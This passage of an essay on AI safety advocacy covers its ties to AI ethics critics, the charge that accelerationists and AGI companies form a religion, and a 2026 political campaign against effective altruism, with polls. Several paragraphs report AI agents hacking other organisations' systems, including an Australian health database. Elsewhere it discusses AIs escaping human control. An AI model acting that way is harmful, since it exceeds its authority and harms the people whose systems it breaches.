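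Safety researchers' attempts to connect with AI ethics can go unanswered, and audits are a small example. About a third of the safety papers that tried to connect the fields discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reports, but only one of the 21 ethics papers did.

### Jobs, children and data centres

Campaigners have tried to link present and future harms in a less theoretical way. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, argues that AI safety advocates should ally with people who worry about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. Protests about superintelligence in San Francisco attract a couple of hundred people at most. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First calls the everyday worries "symptoms" of a disease that advocates are already fighting, in which a few investors and executives have great power and answer to nobody.

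Several organisations have moved towards treating present and future harms together. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opens by describing companies racing to replace people as carers, creators and workers. It also condemns an "influential fringe" that would alter or replace humanity. In 2023, Gebru and her co-authors accused the Future of Life Institute of wanting something close to this. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* covered layoffs and automated warfare alongside the declaration. In July 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI joined more than 200 signatories of a statement about AI and jobs, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

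One commenter on Transformer's article thought it confused safety with governance, which covers everything society must decide about AI. In a loss of control, an AI acts against the people in charge of it, which makes this a different kind of problem from unemployment. This is largely right, since a perfectly obedient AI could put millions out of work. Competition between companies makes both problems worse, but a law that protects jobs may do nothing to keep an AI under control. Another commenter feared that a left-wing coalition would make the cause partisan and so fail to move a Republican government.

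The policy writer Anton Leicht, whom Transformer interviewed, worries that a movement addressing every AI harm will drop extinction risk when Congress starts to bargain. Advocates reply that the public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, so they may need allies to get it into a bill at all. Both could be right, in which case the coalition would get extinction risk onto the agenda and then trade it away.

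The chosen issues aren't quite the ones the ethics critics raise, either. Jobs, children and data centres are popular causes, but the slogans mostly leave out the traumatised moderators and wrongly arrested people. Job loss is also partly a forecast, and half of the 16 leading economists surveyed in June 2026 expected AI to cause no net change in employment.

### Is it a tactic?

The suspicion that the joint framing is tactical has some basis. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, told Transformer that existential risk is his main concern and that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". To his credit, he is open about this, but people drawn in by the other issues may still feel used. Trippenbach and colleagues recommended much the same approach after their message tests.

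According to gu-log's *Andrew Ng Dissects the 'Anti-AI Coalition'* (2026), a second-hand summary, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, a critic of regulation, cited a British study in which messages about extinction failed while messages about war, the environment, jobs and children worked. He gave no full reference, so the study is hard to check. Even if the summary is accurate, a persuasive cause can still be sincere, since many people who fear extinction also object to chatbots harming children.

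Outsiders can learn more from what advocates do when work on present harms does not help prevent future ones. Supporting a law on wrongful arrests that does nothing about superintelligence, or paying for such work from a budget meant for preventing extinction, would show more commitment than mentioning bias in a newsletter. Advocates could also share control of their organisations. One anonymous commenter on Transformer's article described joining these organisations as an outsider and being "made to feel crazy or ostracized" for not believing predictions of doom. This is only one account, but another commenter agreed strongly, and an ethics critic would probably expect the same treatment.

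Some people who study AI's present failings have accepted common ground with safety advocates. Narayanan and Kapoor did so on policy, and Kasirzadeh has built much of her work on it, though she is now also at Google DeepMind, which won't reassure every critic. The name of one professional body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, includes both safety and ethics.

Bender has refused this approach. In 2023 she rejected even the word "schism" because it implied that a single community had split. Bristow and colleagues quote her as saying that elites are interested in extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". Shared rules on audits wouldn't change her mind about that.

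Bernie Sanders was probably the politician best placed to make the joint framing acceptable to the critics, because he has spent his career attacking the concentration of wealth and power that she and her co-authors complained about. In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in Berkeley, and he later hosted a panel on AI's existential threat that included Max Tegmark. But in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) called the panel the latest stop on his "descent into doomerism".

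## Does it work to reply that AI accelerationists and AGI companies are the real religion?

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna describe Bernie Sanders's interest in superintelligence almost as a religious conversion. Safety advocates can reply that the believers are the people racing to build AGI, who expect a machine to end disease and poverty, and that those who warn about the race are the sceptics.

There is plenty of material for this reply, but very little of it comes from AI safety advocates. Most comes from journalists and from critics who dislike both camps, which limits how advocates can use it.

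### Andreessen's creed

Four months after he called AI risk a cult, Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which takes a religious form. He began many lines with "We believe", wrote "I am here to bring the good news", which is what the word "gospel" means, and called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone". He also wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". When the artist Grosser blacked out most of the manifesto, the headings he left visible included "The Enemy" and "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism".

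Andreessen anticipated this objection and wrote that techno-optimists "are not Utopians", because they take people as they are, test ideas empirically and expect change to come at the margin. He also argued that the best moral defence of markets is that they occupy people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions".

Journalists mostly mocked Andreessen's manifesto without calling it a religion. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disputed his claim that it isn't utopian. An article in Fortune (2023) compared its style to Milton's blank verse and quoted its invitation to join, "The water is warm." Elizabeth Spiers came closer to a religious comparison in The Nation's *Palantir's Manifesto Promises a Dystopian Future*, writing that such posts by technology founders serve as "a kind of evangelicalism"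 for rule by technocrats. The most direct comparison came from an admirer, Max Olson, who recommended the text when Andreessen put it on Substack, calling it very close to his own belief system and asking whether it was "slowly moving toward religion status".

A list of beliefs is weak evidence of a religion, since political parties write such lists too. Some of Andreessen's beliefs are ordinary economics, such as William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces. The line about murder matters more, because it casts people who disagree about policy as killers. It also resembles the reasoning that worries critics of longtermism. With a huge number of lives at stake, almost any delay looks monstrous if AI could save them, and so does almost any haste if AI could end them.

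### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationists have a stranger founding text. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, derive the duty to build AI quickly from physics. ("Beff Jezos" is the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon.) Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter driven by a source of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
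2. Life is a case of this, because organisms that copy themselves use up energy faster. Intelligence helps them to find more.
3. Capitalism is a form of intelligence too, since it moves resources to whatever uses them best.
4. Heavy regulation reduces variety, so the system adapts more slowly.
5. People should therefore help the process along, towards a "technocapital singularity".

They describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and as following the "will of the universe". These phrases may be less religious than they sound, since the second is in quotation marks in the original and by "faith" they may mean little more than an economist's trust in markets. But they say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so they could still count a future in which machines replaced human beings as a success.

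The physics that Jezos and bayeslord cite doesn't fully support their conclusion. The theorem they cite compares a process with the same process run backwards. If a process produces σ units of entropy, it is about e^σ times as likely as its reverse. For σ = 10 that is about 22,000 times, which is why a burnt log doesn't turn back into wood. But the theorem doesn't show that a log will catch fire, and many never do. To conclude that the universe favours whatever burns the most energy, they would also have to show that such futures are easy to reach.

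Even if they showed that, it wouldn't follow that anyone ought to help. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* made this point by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer, telling her that her death is the will of the universe and that her body will return nitrogen to the soil.

AI safety advocates don't need to call the accelerationist idea a religion to answer it. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on a rationalist forum, more usefully sets out the idea as a claim about thermodynamics, which readers can check.

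### Building a god

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, founded a church called Way of the Future. He registered it as a religious organisation devoted to a godhead based on AI, closed it a few years later, and said in 2023 that he was reviving it. He is the only clear case of someone in the industry calling his own project a religion, and the others didn't join him, so his church is weak evidence about them.

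The most detailed reports of devotion inside a company come from the journalist Karen Hao. Her book about OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), opens with a saying that Sam Altman quoted on his blog in 2013: "The most successful people build religions." According to Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push* (2026), Altman added that the best way to build a religion seemed to be to build a company. Hao told TechCrunch that she had interviewed people whose voices shook "from the fervor of their beliefs in AGI". When Big Think asked her whether OpenAI was cultish, she said that many Silicon Valley companies cultivate a sense of mission, but that OpenAI went further.

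Hao's best-known scene is a retreat in the Sierra Nevada. Patheos' *The Ideological Pursuit of the Machine God* (2026) retells how senior scientists in bathrobes sat round a firepit while Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, burnt an effigy "representing AGI". In Hao's reporting, the effigy represented an AI that wasn't aligned with human wishes, and burning it was a promise to destroy such an AI. Sutskever later left to found a company called Safe Superintelligence. The scene is the most religious in Hao's book, but it is weak support for the counter-accusation because the ritual was about AI safety.

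Hao calls the belief in AGI quasi-religious because, she says, there is no scientific evidence that anyone can build it, and because believers can't explain how it would lead to utopia or apocalypse. One researcher told her that after AGI, "Everything becomes perfect." Her argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. In October 2026, the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #189* that OpenAI had released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. Those solutions make the expectation of very capable machines look less like pure faith, though they aren't AGI. Her complaint about missing explanations also applies more to the researcher she quoted than to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has explained at book length, rightly or wrongly, how he thinks AI would kill everyone.

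### Who draws the parallel, and whom it covers

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute is the clearest example of an AI safety advocate who makes the counter-accusation. In October 2024 he urged the Catholic Church, at one of the Vatican's academies, to draw a moral line against "the hubristic pursuit of a digital god AGI", according to Dossier's *The Missionaries of AI Doom*. To Catholics, who don't object to religion, a digital god is an idol, and the complaint is that engineers worship the wrong thing. The argument suits a church much better than a Senate office, where "religion" would mean only that the companies are irrational.

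This reply also gave accusers something new to attack. The Future of Life Institute offers religious organisations grants of $30,000 to $300,000 for projects on the race to AGI. Dossier, a hostile outlet, described this as an effective altruist machine recruiting a new "congregation". Such criticism is predictable when the institute calls its opponents' project a false god and also pays clergy to spread its own message.

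Most of the others who draw the parallel apply it to safety advocates too. Hao speaks of one "AGI religion" with two factions, "boomers" who expect utopia and "doomers" who expect extinction. Craig Johnson, who writes a newsletter about fascism, uses almost the same scheme in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy* (2026), where he describes a single movement awaiting a "Machine God". He isn't very reliable on the people involved, since he thinks effective altruists fund work on asteroids and AI rather than saving lives in poor countries, when they do both. In the Washington Post opinion piece *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, Shullenberger (2026) writes that the rivalry between Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI recalls "the feuds of splinter sects", and he calls Yudkowsky a prophet.

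Émile Torres has the strongest evidence for treating the camps as one. Torres's 2024 Salon article, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, traces the race to build AGI back to people who now fear it. Torres compares the doomers to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be captain. In 2001 Yudkowsky started a mailing list whose topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the moment when AI begins to improve itself. In 2006 he co-founded the Singularity Summit with Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, and Hassabis then asked Thiel for money. Thiel gave $1.85 million to start DeepMind. Altman has written that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI".

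The comparison is unfair to people who changed their minds, as Yudkowsky did, and to those such as Bengio who came to the worry from outside. But Torres is right that both camps come partly from the same small scene. In a later post, *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Torres calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult" and Anthropic basically one of its organisations. Another, *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026), announces plans for an institute to oppose the ideologies behind the attempt to build a "Digital God".

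| Who | Role | Whom the parallel covers |
|---|---|---|
| Olson | Admirer of the manifesto | Techno-optimists and e/acc |
| Tegmark | AI safety advocate | People building AGI |
| Hao | Journalist | People building AGI, both boomers and doomers |
| Shullenberger | Opinion writer | AI companies and Yudkowsky |
| Johnson | Newsletter writer | Optimists and doomers |
| Torres | Critic of effective altruism and longtermism | Optimists and doomers |

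Quoting Hao against OpenAI therefore creates a problem for safety advocates. She argues that AGI is an article of faith, and advocates' own warnings assume that AGI can be built. The computer scientist Cal Newport shows where Hao's argument leads. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he blames the companies' "ideological commitments" for their behaviour, and he is especially scornful of Anthropic employees who imply that they would risk a catastrophe to realise their vision.

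Advocates can honestly make only the narrower claim that confidence in a good outcome rests on faith. That claim has some force, because Andreessen asked what would falsify the worry about AI but doesn't say in his manifesto what would falsify his own belief that AI is "a universal problem solver".

### Answering a charge with the same charge

Philosophers call this reply *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", and usually classify it as a fallacy. If a smoker tells you that smoking causes cancer, pointing out that he smokes doesn't make the claim false. Likewise, AI safety could be a cult even if Andreessen's manifesto were entirely religious.

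But the reply is legitimate against someone who uses the charge to disqualify people. In June 2023, Andreessen argued roughly that movements with the marks of a millenarian cult shouldn't shape policy, that AI risk has those marks, and that lawmakers should therefore ignore it. If his own movement has those marks, the first premise disqualifies him too. He can then either drop the premise, in which case he needs an argument about AI itself, or keep it and stop giving advice. The reply shows only that he applies his rule selectively.

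This reply has no effect on Torres, who applies the rule to everyone, and it does little to persuade a bystander. A senator who hears each side call the other a cult has no reason to believe only one of them, and may conclude, as Shullenberger more or less did, that the dispute is a feud between sects. That conclusion probably suits the accelerationists better, because a senator who loses interest won't push for the new laws that safety advocates want and accelerationists oppose.

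Advocates who call their opponents worshippers will also find it hard to make a better complaint, that their critics rely on ad hominem attacks. In *AI #189*, thezvi objected to "the ad hominem attack against anyone and any group" connected with AI safety.

Advocates can avoid these problems by replying that many movements have founders, prophecies, sacrifices and revered texts, and that these features don't show whether a movement's claims are true. Many British and American campaigners against slavery were religious. Quakers organised much of the early work and spoke of divine judgement, and they were right about slavery. But the same reasoning defends e/acc against the charge, so to be consistent, an advocate who uses it has to stop joking about patron saints.

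The reply also has a limit, because some similarities to a cult do bear on whether a group can be trusted. Unlike robes and bonfires, holding a belief that no evidence could change is a reason for distrust, and so is punishing members who leave. Advocates still have to answer those points with evidence about themselves, such as which of their forecasts turned out right or wrong.

### Palantir on Lenin

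Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that secular people in Silicon Valley fill "the God-shaped hole in their heart with AGI", according to Briefly's *Palantir CTO says AI doomerism is driven by a lack of religion*. He also called doomerism a "fundraising shtick". The two explanations are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that doomers are sincere and the second implies that they aren't. Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* summarises an essay he wrote in September 2026, in which he accused effective altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans.

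That month he also compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism in a post on X, as Yáñez-Richards reported for the Spanish news agency EFE. In both, he said, a vanguard claims special knowledge of the future, whether history's inevitable course or humanity's probable one, and concludes that an enlightened few must restrain everyone else for their own good.

The comparison with Lenin's party is partly fair, since a handful of researchers do want to stop other people from building something. But the same description fits anyone who has asked for a rule based on expert knowledge, including the engineers who wrote building codes. Lenin's party ruled without letting voters remove it, whereas advocates mostly ask elected governments to pass laws. The word "probable" also matters, because someone who gives a 10% chance of disaster admits that it may well not happen. Certainty about where history is going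 is easier to find in e/acc's talk of a singularity and the will of the universe, though e/accs want fewer restraints.

Sankar's own colleagues show how freely people make such comparisons. In August 2026 Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that the company had "Marxist overtones". *The one-directional radicalism of Alex Karp* (Stanciuc, 2026) replied that the idea, taken seriously, counts against Palantir itself, because it owns the infrastructure. Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel has warned that an Antichrist might hold technology back, and *Capitalising on Catastrophe* (Toscano, 2026) notes that his candidate was the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg.

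Sankar also asked Douthat a substantive question. He accepted that AI models keep improving, but asked why anyone should expect a cliff at which they "somehow turn us into house cats". Pointing to Andreessen's saints or Sutskever's bonfire doesn't answer that question, though the September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion attempts to answer it.

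## What did the campaign against effective altruism in autumn 2026 show?

Shyam Sankar wrote his attacks on effective altruists in September 2026, when much of the Trump administration was attacking them too. Officials with power over AI policy denounced the movement on government accounts, and a memo about it by one of Donald Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House. Advocates had been answering the cult charge for more than three years by then, so the campaign was a hard test of their answers. The results are difficult to interpret, though, because news of AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers kept appearing during the campaign.

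### From a resignation to a slogan

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic around 8 September. According to Peter Singer's Project Syndicate article *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he left because researchers at the company believed that AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Coxon's description of his colleagues' beliefs gave critics who suspected a doomsday sect a former insider's account of one. It also let critics who suspected concealment ask why the company had left it to him to speak, although Dario Amodei had publicly given his own 25% estimate a year earlier.

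On 12 September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down so that people could learn to control the technology. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk broadly agreed, so the heads of four rival companies now supported a position that accusers had treated as a cult belief.

Trump rejected it at once. On 14 September he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and called the whole thing a hoax, according to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). On social media he compared fear of AI to "Russiagate" and to his own impeachments.

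Trump attacked a belief, while the Pentagon attacked a group of people. By 15 September it had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. Singer at first took the post for satire, and wondered how an administration that had set up a Department of Government Efficiency could oppose effectiveness. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks said that organisations linked to effective altruism were part of what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that the rules they wanted could handicap the United States against its rivals. By 17 September, Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, had described effective altruists as the administration's chosen enemy.

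Officials targeted a movement that most Americans had never heard of partly because of an older quarrel with Anthropic. In February the company had refused to lift its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that work without human intervention. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complaining of "sanctimonious rhetoric" used to "strong arm the United States military into submission". His complaint fits the February dispute well, but it makes little sense as a reply to people who want AI companies to slow down.

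Convenience probably mattered too. To call the danger itself a hoax, Trump had to contradict Musk, whom he had once called a super genius, and many of the researchers who build the systems. The Economist, in the leader Hindustan Times reprinted, thought critics of doomerism found it easier "to play the nerd than the ball". Forlini describes the attacks as a way to discredit anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. She also lists more ordinary motives, such as fears of losing ground to China or of a slowdown sinking a stock market that AI companies had lifted.

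### Whose memo, and whose word

On 24 September, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) revealed a memo that had begun to circulate in the White House that week. Singer gives its title, which translates roughly as "Effective altruism: opposition research file". Opposition research is the damaging material that political campaigns collect about their rivals. The memo's author claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". A section on "The Anthropic knot" covered Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky.

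AFP called this "a White House memo", but Curi and Caputo write that its author doesn't work for the White House. An outside adviser can send officials whatever he likes, so the memo is good evidence of what someone close to Trump wanted officials to think, but the Pentagon's posts are better evidence of what the government was willing to say.

Curi and Caputo use "cultish" and "fringe" to sum up how the memo's author portrays the movement, but the passages they quote accuse effective altruists of caring about the wrong beings. Michael called their ideology "dangerous" and "dystopian", and Hegseth called it "defective altruism". The phrase "wacky cult" came from a newspaper, the New York Post. Officials clearly treated effective altruism as an alien belief system, which is close to calling it a cult. But reporters and columnists supplied much of the cult language, and readers who saw it in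 a story about a White House memo could easily think it was the government's.

Citing Turing laureates, holding debates and running criticism contests could help answer the claim that a closed group believes something irrational, but not the charge of "shrimp over families", which is about loyalty.

That claim has some basis. Some effective altruists do pay for work on the welfare of farmed shrimp, though this doesn't mean they neglect their children. The Economist rejected the charge of cultishness as too crude but agreed that the movement's calculations play down duties such as looking after one's family. "Foreigners over citizens" is an unfriendly summary of Singer's view that distance doesn't reduce the duty to save a life. Opponents can attack that view, but they aren't exposing a secret, because Singer has argued for it openly since 1972.

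The memo also included abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", though Curi and Caputo note that it doesn't directly tie these to Amodei. It calls Singer the movement's philosophical touchstone. He objects that it brings up his most controversial views on subjects unrelated to effective altruism, without giving his reasons for them or showing that they had influenced anyone in the movement, and he thinks it exaggerates his importance. Effective altruists' own survey would have provided better material. In 2024, according to Forlini, about 70% of respondents leaned left, about 69% were male, 75% were white, and their average age was 32. Those figures make it easy to present the movement as a clique that doesn't resemble the country.

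### How Anthropic and the movement answered

Anthropic again distanced itself from effective altruism. Curi and Caputo contrasted its earlier denials with the memo, and noted that Dario Amodei had promoted AI's benefits. But officials had other complaints about Amodei and Anthropic that a more convincing denial wouldn't have addressed. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that, months earlier, the White House had advised against a meeting with Trump because "Dario's a little too weird". Officials also thought Anthropic employed too many Democrats and "strange Californians".

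Singer took the opposite course and defended the movement under his own name. In the Project Syndicate article he pointed to lives saved through GiveWell's recommended charities and to a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists. In the survey, 61% would have spent the movement's resources on the present suffering of people and animals, while 35% preferred long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He added that he has never been an "AI doomer" and has often criticised the attention some effective altruists give to extinction. This is relevant because officials treated fear of AI as the whole movement. He wasn't disowning AI safety, though, and thinks controlling AI has become an urgent present problem.

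Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, wrote much more combatively on 20 October. He contrasted the movement with Trump's low approval rating and with an administration that had cut aid to the poorest while cutting taxes for the rich. Supporters in the comments enjoyed this. But in the earlier article Singer was alarmed that Trump was turning AI safety into a partisan weapon, and a defence that cites Trump's unpopularity makes AI safety more partisan. A Republican unsure about effective altruism would have found the earlier article easier to accept.

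Singer was also careless about how much money has been directed to GiveWell's charities. He gives the total as more than $2.6 billion in one article and $1.4 billion in the other, both times for about 340,000 lives, which is roughly $7,600 or $4,100 a life. The totals may cover different sets of donations, but a movement that asks people to trust its arithmetic should explain the difference.

The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP for a 9 November article that scrutiny was a reason to open up, because "people are curious to learn about us now." He conceded that "our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". This is a better answer to the memo than anything from Anthropic. Robinson also said it was wrong to equate effective altruism with AI safety, since global health and development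 had for years received much more of the movement's money.

The movement's lack of a leader made this harder. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good to have no leader or spokesperson, even though "sometimes the story doesn't get told". AFP's reporter therefore also talked to people at a conference in New York in mid-October. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who had been sceptical himself, told AFP that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take AI risk very seriously today. He meant this as praise, but the memo's author wrote roughly the same thing about a pipeline. His claim is also hard to reconcile with the argument that Hinton and Bengio reached their view independently, and with Singer's reminder that Alan Turing raised the danger in the 1950s.

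### What the pollsters asked

Polls published within about a month put public worry about AI's threat to humanity at anywhere from 33% to 73%, mostly because they asked different questions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Politico's widely quoted 63% counts everyone who saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

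Two other polls dealt more with what to do about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most people feared AI models would harm humans on their own, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll on the speed of development by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

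| Poll | When | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | 17% almost certain AI will destroy humanity, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk; 48% would pause development, 31% would continue |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, margin of error 2.5 points | Majority for slowing AI but not stopping it |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Americans nationally | 73% concerned about a threat to human survival; 86% for independent safety standards |
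| AP-NORC | Released 8 October | US adults | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | October | US adults on Ipsos's panel | 33% see a high risk of extinction; 57% say AI is bad for society |

The results of the Politico and ABC polls are closer than their headlines suggest. The two strongest answers to Politico's question total 37%, close to ABC's 33%. According to Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, 15% of Politico's respondents thought the risk extremely small, 7% thought there was none, and 15% couldn't say.

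Forlini suggested that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration's campaign began, and cited the 63% figure from Politico's poll. But a single poll can't show growth, and Public First conducted this one from 13 to 15 September, just as the campaign was starting.

Older polls suggest that opinion hasn't moved much. In May 2023, 61% of the 4,415 adults polled by Reuters/Ipsos agreed that AI could threaten the future of civilisation, according to Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023). Later that year, a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Singer writes that Ipsos found 66% of adults in favour of slowing down in March 2026, which is close to AP-NORC's 64% in October. The wording differs each time, so small changes mean nothing,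 but the polls show no large rise or fall.

### Did Republicans follow the president?

National averages could hide an effect, because the administration was speaking mainly to its own supporters. If the campaign worked, Republicans should have become less worried, while Democrats stayed as worried or became more so.

The best earlier measurement of opinion on AI by party is Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, a poll of 1,001 registered voters taken from 17 to 20 April 2026, before the summer's hacks. Fox asked whether people had a favourable opinion of AI, and ABC asked in October whether AI was good or bad for society. The questions are similar enough for a rough comparison.

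| | Unfavourable opinion of AI, April | AI is bad for society, October |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 54% | 57% |
| Democrats | 61% | 63% |
| Independents | 64% | 58% |
| Republicans | at most 47% | 47% |

Fox reported only that 53% of Republicans were favourable, so at most 47% were unfavourable. Neither the hacks nor the campaign seems to have changed either party's general view of AI. The gap between the parties was already there in April.

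Republicans may have become less worried about extinction. In mid-September 34% of Trump's 2024 voters chose one of Politico's two strongest answers, and in October only 24% of Republicans told ABC that the risk was high. Among Democrats the figures were 43% and 40%. A successful campaign could produce this pattern, but wording could explain all of it, since "significant" sounds milder than "high". The groups also differ, because Politico sorted people by how they had voted and ABC by party. Even so, about half of Republicans told AP-NORC in October that AI was developing too fast, a view their president had called a hoax, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats.

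### The hacks or the attacks?

Even a clear shift in opinion would be hard to attribute to the campaign, because it ran at about the same time as news that made people fear AI. The attack on Hugging Face came in July. In late September, in the week of the memo, CNN reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government health database. On 28 September OpenAI dropped plans to release its newest model after tests suggested it was too dangerous. People interviewed in October could have been responding to this news, to the campaign, or to both.

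How people ranked the risks of AI suggests that their fears came from the summer's hacks rather than from a public debate about effective altruism. When ABC asked about a list of risks, AI breaking into secure computer systems ranked first and extinction last. 73% of people, including majorities in every party, saw a high risk of such break-ins.

Ordinary people also have their own reasons to worry about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator* when talking about killer machines. If an official persuaded Theusch that effective altruists are dangerous, that would give him no reason to stop worrying about self-driving trucks or killer machines.

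A pollster could separate the two causes cheaply by showing a random half of respondents the Pentagon's post, then asking everyone about AI rules and about effective altruism. The pollsters above asked about AI. Almost the only evidence on support for effective altruism itself is Singer's claim, citing The Economist, that most people who know its principles support it. This is weak evidence about the country, because people who have chosen to learn the principles are more likely to sympathise with them. Singer also treats public concern about AI as proof that effective altruists agree with the public. They do on that question, but someone can want AI slowed down and still find the movement peculiar.

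### Accusers from left and right

The accusers didn't soften, and they disagreed about what was wrong with effective altruism. Torres had renewed the cult charge in December 2025, nine months before the Pentagon took an interest. Gyauch-Lewis argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (The New Republic, 12 October 2026) that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified their wealth. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous.

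After the midterm elections, the conservative economist Stephen Moore attacked effective altruism simply as bad philanthropy. In Hot Air's *Do Altruists Make the World a Better Place?* (2026), he argued that charity often breeds dependency, and listed failures such as coercive population control and the banning of the pesticide DDT. Both began decades before effective altruism existed. He also complained that good intentions don't guarantee good results, but GiveWell was founded because of that same concern. Still, effective altruists can answer his argument with evidence, which they can't do with the label "wacky cult".

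Students at Harvard revived the concealment charge that month. The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* objected that the Centre for Effective Altruism pays recent graduates to organise on campus, where they attend classes and, the article claims, pass as undergraduates. Much of its evidence comes from the Centre's job advertisement, which sought people who could tell which "framings" of the ideas would attract the most students. Recruiting 18-year-olds by choosing the most attractive framing looks bad for a movement that prizes honest reasoning, and organisers who hide their job from students would deserve the criticism, although churches and trade unions also pay organisers and the advertisement was public. The Salient also claimed that donations usually go to preventing unlikely world-ending disasters, which conflicts with Robinson's account of where the money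 goes.

Then Manifund, which raises money for effective altruist projects, gave the movement's critics a story by hiring Caroline Ellison, who ran Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm Alameda Research and was convicted of fraud. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) led with her photograph on 23 November. It argued that a movement which promised to extend its concern to distant strangers now spends more and more of its money on itself. People who have served a sentence need jobs, and the decision was hardly groupthink, since Jacobin itself mentioned "considerable uproar" over the appointment. But two weeks after Robinson had talked about explaining the movement better, an outsider could reasonably ask why Ellison's job had to be at an organization that handles donations.

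Reporters mostly treated the campaign itself as the story. Axios called effective altruism Trump's "bogeyman", Fortune called it his "villain", and both explained what the movement believes before giving the case against it. AFP quoted insults such as "AI Doomsday Cartel" but attributed them to their sources, in that case the Daily Caller. This coverage probably explained the movement more than Robinson and his colleagues could have done through paid publicity. The partisan press used the hostile labels as its own, but it had little reason to care what the Centre for Effective Altruism said.

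### Congress and the midterms

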